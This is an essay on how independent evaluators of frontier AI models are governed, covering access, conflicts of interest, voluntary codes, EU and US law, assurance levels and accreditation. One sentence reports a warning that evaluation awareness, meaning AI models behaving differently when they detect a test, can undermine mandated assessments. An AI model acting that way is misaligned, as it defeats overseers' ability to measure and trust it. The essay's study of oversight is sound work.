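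Facebook gave critics a reason to distrust privacy as a justification for withdrawing access. In August 2021 it closed the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertisements with data from volunteers' browsers. Facebook said it was protecting users' privacy in line with a Federal Trade Commission order. The commission replied publicly that the order didn't prevent exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. An evaluator given a similar explanation can ask which rule applies and whose data is at risk, and publish the answer.

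### When the developer stops cooperating

A safe harbour protects an evaluator's access as a customer, but it doesn't oblige a developer to share its next unreleased model with an evaluator that criticised the last one. An evaluator can ask for a contract that lets the developer end access early only for listed reasons, such as a security breach, and requires it to give the reason in writing. The developer can still decline to renew the contract when it expires.

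Before it sends anyone a critical draft, the evaluator should save complete logs on its own computers wherever the contract allows, finish any runs that need privileged access, and set aside enough money to buy ordinary access if free use ends. If it has to work on the developer's machines, it can ask for a third party to hold a copy of the records. These steps let the evaluator keep the evidence for a finding the developer dislikes, even if it loses access.

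If the developer withdraws access, the evaluator should publish the date, the reason given and which planned tests it can no longer run. It shouldn't describe the decision as retaliation without evidence, because the developer may have changed access for all evaluators. Other evaluators can help by disclosing whether they kept their access. If a developer drops only the evaluator that criticised it, readers have good reason to question favourable reports from those that remain.

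## Who writes and enforces the rules for evaluators

An evaluator that loses its access can tell readers, but it can't make the developer restore it. A developer has little recourse if an evaluator ignores its comments and publishes a careless report. Good norms do little in these cases unless someone outside the relationship can hold both sides to them. Evaluators have written rules for themselves, security companies have written some jointly with their testers, AI developers have published guidance, and lawmakers have made a few duties mandatory.

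### The evaluators' own code

Evaluators wrote their own standard for the conditions under which they wanted to work. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators, published AEF-1 in December 2025. Its full title refers to "minimum operating conditions" for independent evaluations, and Transluce's *Governance* describes it as a standard and checklist. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, founded the Forum and chairs it. METR contributed to the standard, according to METR's *Careers*, and the launch invitation, Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*, lists speakers from several testing groups.

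The clearest rule, as Kalkar and colleagues report it, is that people should take no part in evaluating a company if they or their immediate family own equity in it. Citing AEF-1, they also report that evaluators need access to a system's intermediate states, and that developers have drawn complaints for withholding information and demanding results too quickly.

Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1 has large gaps. Its check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. An evaluator must disclose if a competitor owns it, but the standard doesn't expressly forbid a competitor from controlling it. Donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

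One example is a man called Andy, who starts an AI company with his sister, then gives her his shares and leaves to found an evaluation group. Their father, whom they had asked to invest in the company, funds the group through his charity. While Andy is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job there at four times his salary. A rule against evaluating a company in which immediate family hold shares would stop Andy only if a sister counts as immediate family. Andy also worries that the company will stop inviting him to do evaluations if his report is harsh. A recusal rule could deal with the job offer but not with this worry, because every evaluator with privileged access shares it. Somebody other than the developer would have to guarantee the access.

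Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, counts twelve organisations in the Forum and objects to their shared funders and ties to the industry. For example, a METR board member was a founding adviser to Transluce, and the head of another evaluation group, Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that some evaluators have also been attacked for their closeness to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement whose donors fund much AI safety work. These connections make the members poor judges of one another's compliance, though they don't make a test result wrong.

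The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September 2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, covers evaluators who work inside companies. It says that no frontier AI company should own or govern such an evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make any payment depend on its findings. It also says that the evaluator should keep full editorial control and disclose its methods, its access and the terms of the work, and that companies should invite several evaluators and let them say where they disagree.

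These conditions are specific enough to check, and current practice doesn't always meet them. Three months before the letter appeared, METR, which had helped with AEF-1, lacked full editorial control over its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, although the letter covers only embedded work. On the day the letter appeared, Anthropic announced a partnership on embedded evaluation with the consulting firm Accenture. If Accenture does other significant business with Anthropic, it doesn't meet the letter's conditions, and the Forum can only point this out.

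A voluntary code can still help if readers can see who follows it. Each member could publish a completed AEF-1 checklist with every report and explain any "no". The Forum could then pay an outsider with different funders to check a random sample. Without that check, readers can tell from an evaluator's membership which rules it supports, but not which ones it followed.

### Testers and vendors at one table

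Antivirus testing shows what can go wrong when the companies under test help write the rules. The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO) includes both security vendors and testers. In February 2017 two vendors, Cylance and CrowdStrike, objected to testers' practices at a large trade conference. Sophos' *Independent testing isn't perfect but it still helps make security products better* (2017) recounts that AMTSO defended testers' right to check vendors' "bold claims". Sophos, which is also a vendor, agreed with AMTSO.

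A working group of 20 vendors and testers drafted rules for tests, and AMTSO's members and board approved them on 22 May 2018. AMTSO's *Testing Protocol Standard for the Testing of Anti-Malware Solutions* (2018) sets out what testers and vendors should tell each other, and how, in public and private tests. Under the 2019 version, AMTSO will confirm a test as compliant only if it follows the rules. AMTSO believed this would help assure consumers that testers had acted in good faith and without bias, according to The Threat Report (2018).

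There is a good case for such rules. Antivirus software has many settings, and a vendor that knows how a tester configured its product can point out a mistake before it ruins the result. But the same conversation can give the vendor advance notice of the test, and vendors in the drafting group have a say in how much notice they get.

On 18 September 2018 NSS Labs, the testing company whose results CrowdStrike had tried to block the year before, sued AMTSO, CrowdStrike, Symantec and ESET under antitrust law. According to Dark Reading's *NSS Labs Files Antitrust Suit Against Symantec, CrowdStrike, ESET, AMTSO*, it accused the vendors of barring testers that did not comply with the AMTSO standard from testing their products. The complaint also alleged that the vendors had threatened not to do business with testers that voted against the standard, as NSS Labs wanted to do. NSS Labs feared a permanent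 loss of market share, according to Competition Policy International's *NSS Labs files antitrust suit against multiple cybersecurity vendors*.

CrowdStrike told SecurityWeek that the suit was baseless and that NSS Labs was a "pay-to-play" business that obtained products by fraud. Vendors sell security software under licence, so a tester that buys it without disclosing its purpose may break the terms. SecurityWeek also quoted a vendor's complaint that NSS Labs had agreed in April 2017 to correct its published results but hadn't corrected all of them. If the complaint was true, it was a fair reason to want a code.

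A court dismissed antitrust claims against AMTSO in August 2019, according to the reference list in Surf Wiki. That December, NSS Labs dropped its complaint "without prejudice", which left it free to sue again. In its announcement, NSS Labs (2019) said that when it sued, it had evidence leading it to believe that vendors were using AMTSO's protocols to make testers that favoured their products look legitimate. NSS Labs later closed amid financial trouble. No trial established whether the vendors had made the agreement NSS Labs described.

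A vendor that refuses on its own to deal with a tester is making an ordinary commercial choice, but vendors acting together can put the tester out of business and use a reasonable code as a respectable excuse. AI developers could do this more easily than antivirus companies because there are fewer of them and they control all access to their unreleased models. If the four companies in METR's *Frontier Risk Report* agreed to admit only evaluators that followed a jointly written code, an evaluator that rejected one clause would have almost no developers left to assess.

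If a joint body has twelve developers and eight evaluators and decides by simple majority, the developers win every vote on which they agree. If each group has to approve a rule separately, neither can impose one on the other, though either can block one. Developers should also publicly promise that they won't make compliance with the body's rules a condition of testing products already on sale, and that no evaluator will lose access because of how it voted.

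### The developers' guidance

The leading AI developers have their own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (August 2025) describes three uses of outside assessors: confirming a developer's own work, testing the model with different methods, and supplying skills the developer lacks.

The Frontier Model Forum's most useful advice is on confirming a developer's results. Assessors can repeat the developer's tests, examine whether those tests measure the right thing, or review the whole argument from the results to the decision to release. Repeating everything is expensive, so the Forum suggests concentrating on results that are surprising, important for safety or close to a threshold. For example, if a developer reports that its model falls just short of a dangerous ability, an outside assessor should rerun that test first. The Forum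 also warns reviewers about common reasoning errors, such as treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety.

The developer decides almost everything else. It brings in assessors "where appropriate", at the times and depths it thinks most informative, and gives them the minimum information necessary. The report describes its contents as current and emerging practices "rather than prescribed standards", so a developer that departs from them breaks no rule. It lists independence of judgement as a mark of good assessment but does not give evaluators a right to publish, and it leaves funding and the sharing of findings for later work.

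Guidance of this kind can help a cooperative developer use an evaluator well, but it is no use to an evaluator whose developer has decided that an assessment would not be appropriate.

### What the law requires

By October 2026, California and dozens of countries wanted compulsory AI audits, and lawmakers were still learning about the pitfalls, according to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). The European Union has gone furthest in regulating the most capable models. Its AI Act requires companies to evaluate models that pose "systemic risk", meaning risk large enough to affect society as a whole. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply.

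Companies that sign the Code agree to have qualified independent evaluators test such models, in addition to their own tests. A company can skip the outside test if the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already passed. It can also go ahead if it searches and finds nobody qualified, a limit that *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) discusses. It must then treat the missing evaluation as a source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This second exception is weak because the company does the searching. It could offer a week of access on terms that no careful evaluator would accept, then report that nobody suitable had come forward. It should have to publish the terms it offered.

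The Code also covers models already on the market. Signatories give some outside evaluators free access and promise not to retaliate against those who act in good faith. Their disclosure rules can't delay publication by more than 30 business days, except in unusual cases, such as when publishing a finding would increase the danger. This limit is close to the 30-day deadline Anthropic adopted for serious flaws in other companies' software.

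The Code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it, but the Act binds every company that offers such a model in the EU. If a company's documents don't show whether it has complied, the European Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can demand access to the model and, since August 2026, fine a company that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This is the closest equivalent in AI to the power of American nuclear inspectors, who can inspect without being invited.

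California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires much less. A large developer must describe how it uses outsiders to assess catastrophic risks and, when it releases a new model, report how much those outsiders were involved. A developer that used no outsiders can say so and still comply. The requirement lets readers compare outsider involvement across companies, but it doesn't give evaluators any access.

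Kalkar and colleagues list several newer American laws, most of which have yet to take full effect.

| Rule | What it requires | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Outside evaluation of the riskiest models, with exceptions | Companies that signed |
| California SB 53 | Disclosure of the part outsiders played | Large developers |
| California SB 813 | Proof of expertise, independence and documented methods | Evaluators that want an official designation |
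| California AB 1405 | Registration with the state by 2029 | AI auditors |
| Illinois SB 315 | An independent audit every year from 2028 | Large developers |

Illinois is the only state in the table that requires developers to undergo an audit. Its law requires auditors to be competent and financially independent but designates no body to decide which ones are. Connecticut is instead piloting a voluntary scheme in which it will approve up to five evaluators. Companies that use one can cite the result as evidence if they are sued. This gives companies a reason to volunteer, but also to look for the most lenient approved evaluator.

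The AI Act and SB 53 both require assessments, but Apollo Research (2026) warns that evaluation awareness can undermine them.

### Four levels of assurance

"Audit" can mean anything from a week of testing a chatbot to months of work inside a company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lowest, AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-1 the best of current practice and recommend it for every frontier developer.

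AAL-2 requires more access to non-public information, relies less on the company's word, and covers the company as a whole. The authors want the most advanced developers to reach it soon. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out the possibility that the company had deceived them in any way that mattered. Neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet, technically or organisationally.

Labels like these could prevent a common misreading. Readers of METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had to find a table and understand its importance to learn that the report depended on unverified assurances from OpenAI. A low level printed at the top would have given the same warning in one line. Brundage and colleagues also propose that a finding lapse automatically when one of its main assumptions stops being true, and that companies be allowed to correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions.

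A level measures how thoroughly the auditors looked, not how safe the company is. Developers will be tempted to blur the two, because "We achieved AAL-2" sounds like a good grade even if the auditors found serious problems. The level should therefore always appear next to the auditors' conclusion. The proposal comes partly from interested parties, since its many contributors include employees of METR, Apollo Research and other groups that could be hired to do the audits. It does call for a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", with standards approved by the government and the power to revoke accreditation.

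### When the evidence is missing

Kalkar and colleagues describe how such an arrangement might work day to day, with evaluators they call independent verification organisations. Before testing, the evaluator would write a plan naming the question, the version of the AI system and the evidence it needs. A company that objected to a request would have to suggest an alternative, and if the two sides couldn't agree, an arbitrator would make a binding decision.

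If evidence is still missing after that, the report should separate what passed, what failed and what the evaluator couldn't assess. "Insufficient evidence" would be a valid finding. Suppose an evaluator asks ten questions about a company's safeguards and the company supplies reassuring records for only seven. The evaluator would report that three safeguards remain unproven because the company withheld the records, whereas weaker rules would let the company announce that it passed every test.

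In the Hugging Face investigation, reporting gaps led OpenAI to supply more records. But OpenAI was only one company, and it was under heavy public scrutiny. Other companies may prefer to leave the gaps unfilled.

A finding of insufficient evidence also needs consequences. Kalkar and colleagues describe a draft bill that Anthropic offered to Congress, under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an "imminent catastrophic risk". An evaluator with too little evidence could hardly find such a risk, so a developer would be safer withholding the records. A better law would treat insufficient evidence as a failure to show safety, at least for the most dangerous abilities, and would give the company a short period to supply what was missing. Evaluators could also misuse this finding to avoid an awkward verdict, so they should have to state what evidence would have settled the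 question and when they asked for it.

After receiving the findings, the company could fix the problems or dispute them. A panel of other evaluators would review technical disputes, and unresolved ones would stay visible in the record. The company and the oversight body would get the full report. Regulators and courts would also get it where the company had to correct something. Everyone else would get only a formal statement of the scope, overall result and limitations. METR already publishes much more than that. If the short statement became the norm, a developer could say more often that nobody outside could check the finding.

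### Is accreditation worth having?

If a respected body tested an evaluator's staff before granting official accreditation, a developer couldn't easily dismiss the evaluator as incompetent, and courts and insurers would know whose reports to take seriously. Kalkar and colleagues suggest borrowing a method from forensic science, in which examiners receive test cases disguised as routine work. An AI accreditor could give an evaluator a model with a planted flaw and see whether the evaluator finds it.

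The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a single body to accredit and fund evaluators. It argues that safety claims still rest entirely on tests run by companies or by vendors they select. That claim overlooks evaluators who test public models without asking permission, and who have the most to lose from a badly designed scheme.

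Accreditation can show that an evaluator is able to do good work, but it doesn't give the evaluator a reason to do it. Gujarat's pollution auditors, for example, were certified and still passed dirty factories. Kalkar and colleagues therefore combine accreditation with pooled funding and reviews of finished work. Their oversight body would review the most consequential evaluations, any that drew credible complaints, and some chosen at random. Random selection matters because a developer could otherwise keep a critical evaluator under permanent investigation just by complaining.

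Accreditation could cost too much for small groups. If it required a secure room, certified staff and a compliance officer, at $300,000 a year, METR could easily afford it, but a university group of three people would have to stop. Kalkar and colleagues propose scaling the paperwork to the evaluator's size and accrediting it for particular kinds of work, which would help small groups.

A track record is harder to scale because an accreditor will want to see past work on advanced models, and developers decide who gets to do that work. Adan and colleagues recommend that each participant in a joint exercise lead at least one subject and get its model access and computing directly, not through the organiser's platform. Without these terms, an institute like Kenya's, which has no documented runs of its own, gains little experience to show an accreditor. An accreditor that values experience should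 help new evaluators gain it, perhaps by giving them supervised access to older models.

Capture may be the greatest risk, because the people qualified to judge AI evaluators mostly come from the same few companies, charities and social circles. Kalkar and colleagues cite a warning that this could produce an intellectual "monoculture". A body made up of such people might sincerely conclude that a critic with unfamiliar methods was incompetent. To reduce this risk, the body should include people from consumer protection, security and statistics, publish its reasons for every refusal, and allow an appeal to somebody it didn't appoint. Most of the institutions in these proposals don't exist yet, so it is still possible to build them this way.

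German courts judge a product tester's conduct only after publication, which is an alternative to licensing testers in advance. Judging conduct afterwards is the better rule for AI models on public sale, where an incompetent evaluator can do limited damage and others can repeat its work. Lawmakers should require accreditation only for evaluators who enter a company by legal right, read its secrets and produce reports that few others can check. If all evaluators needed a licence, whoever controlled the licences could decide which criticism of AI the public heard.
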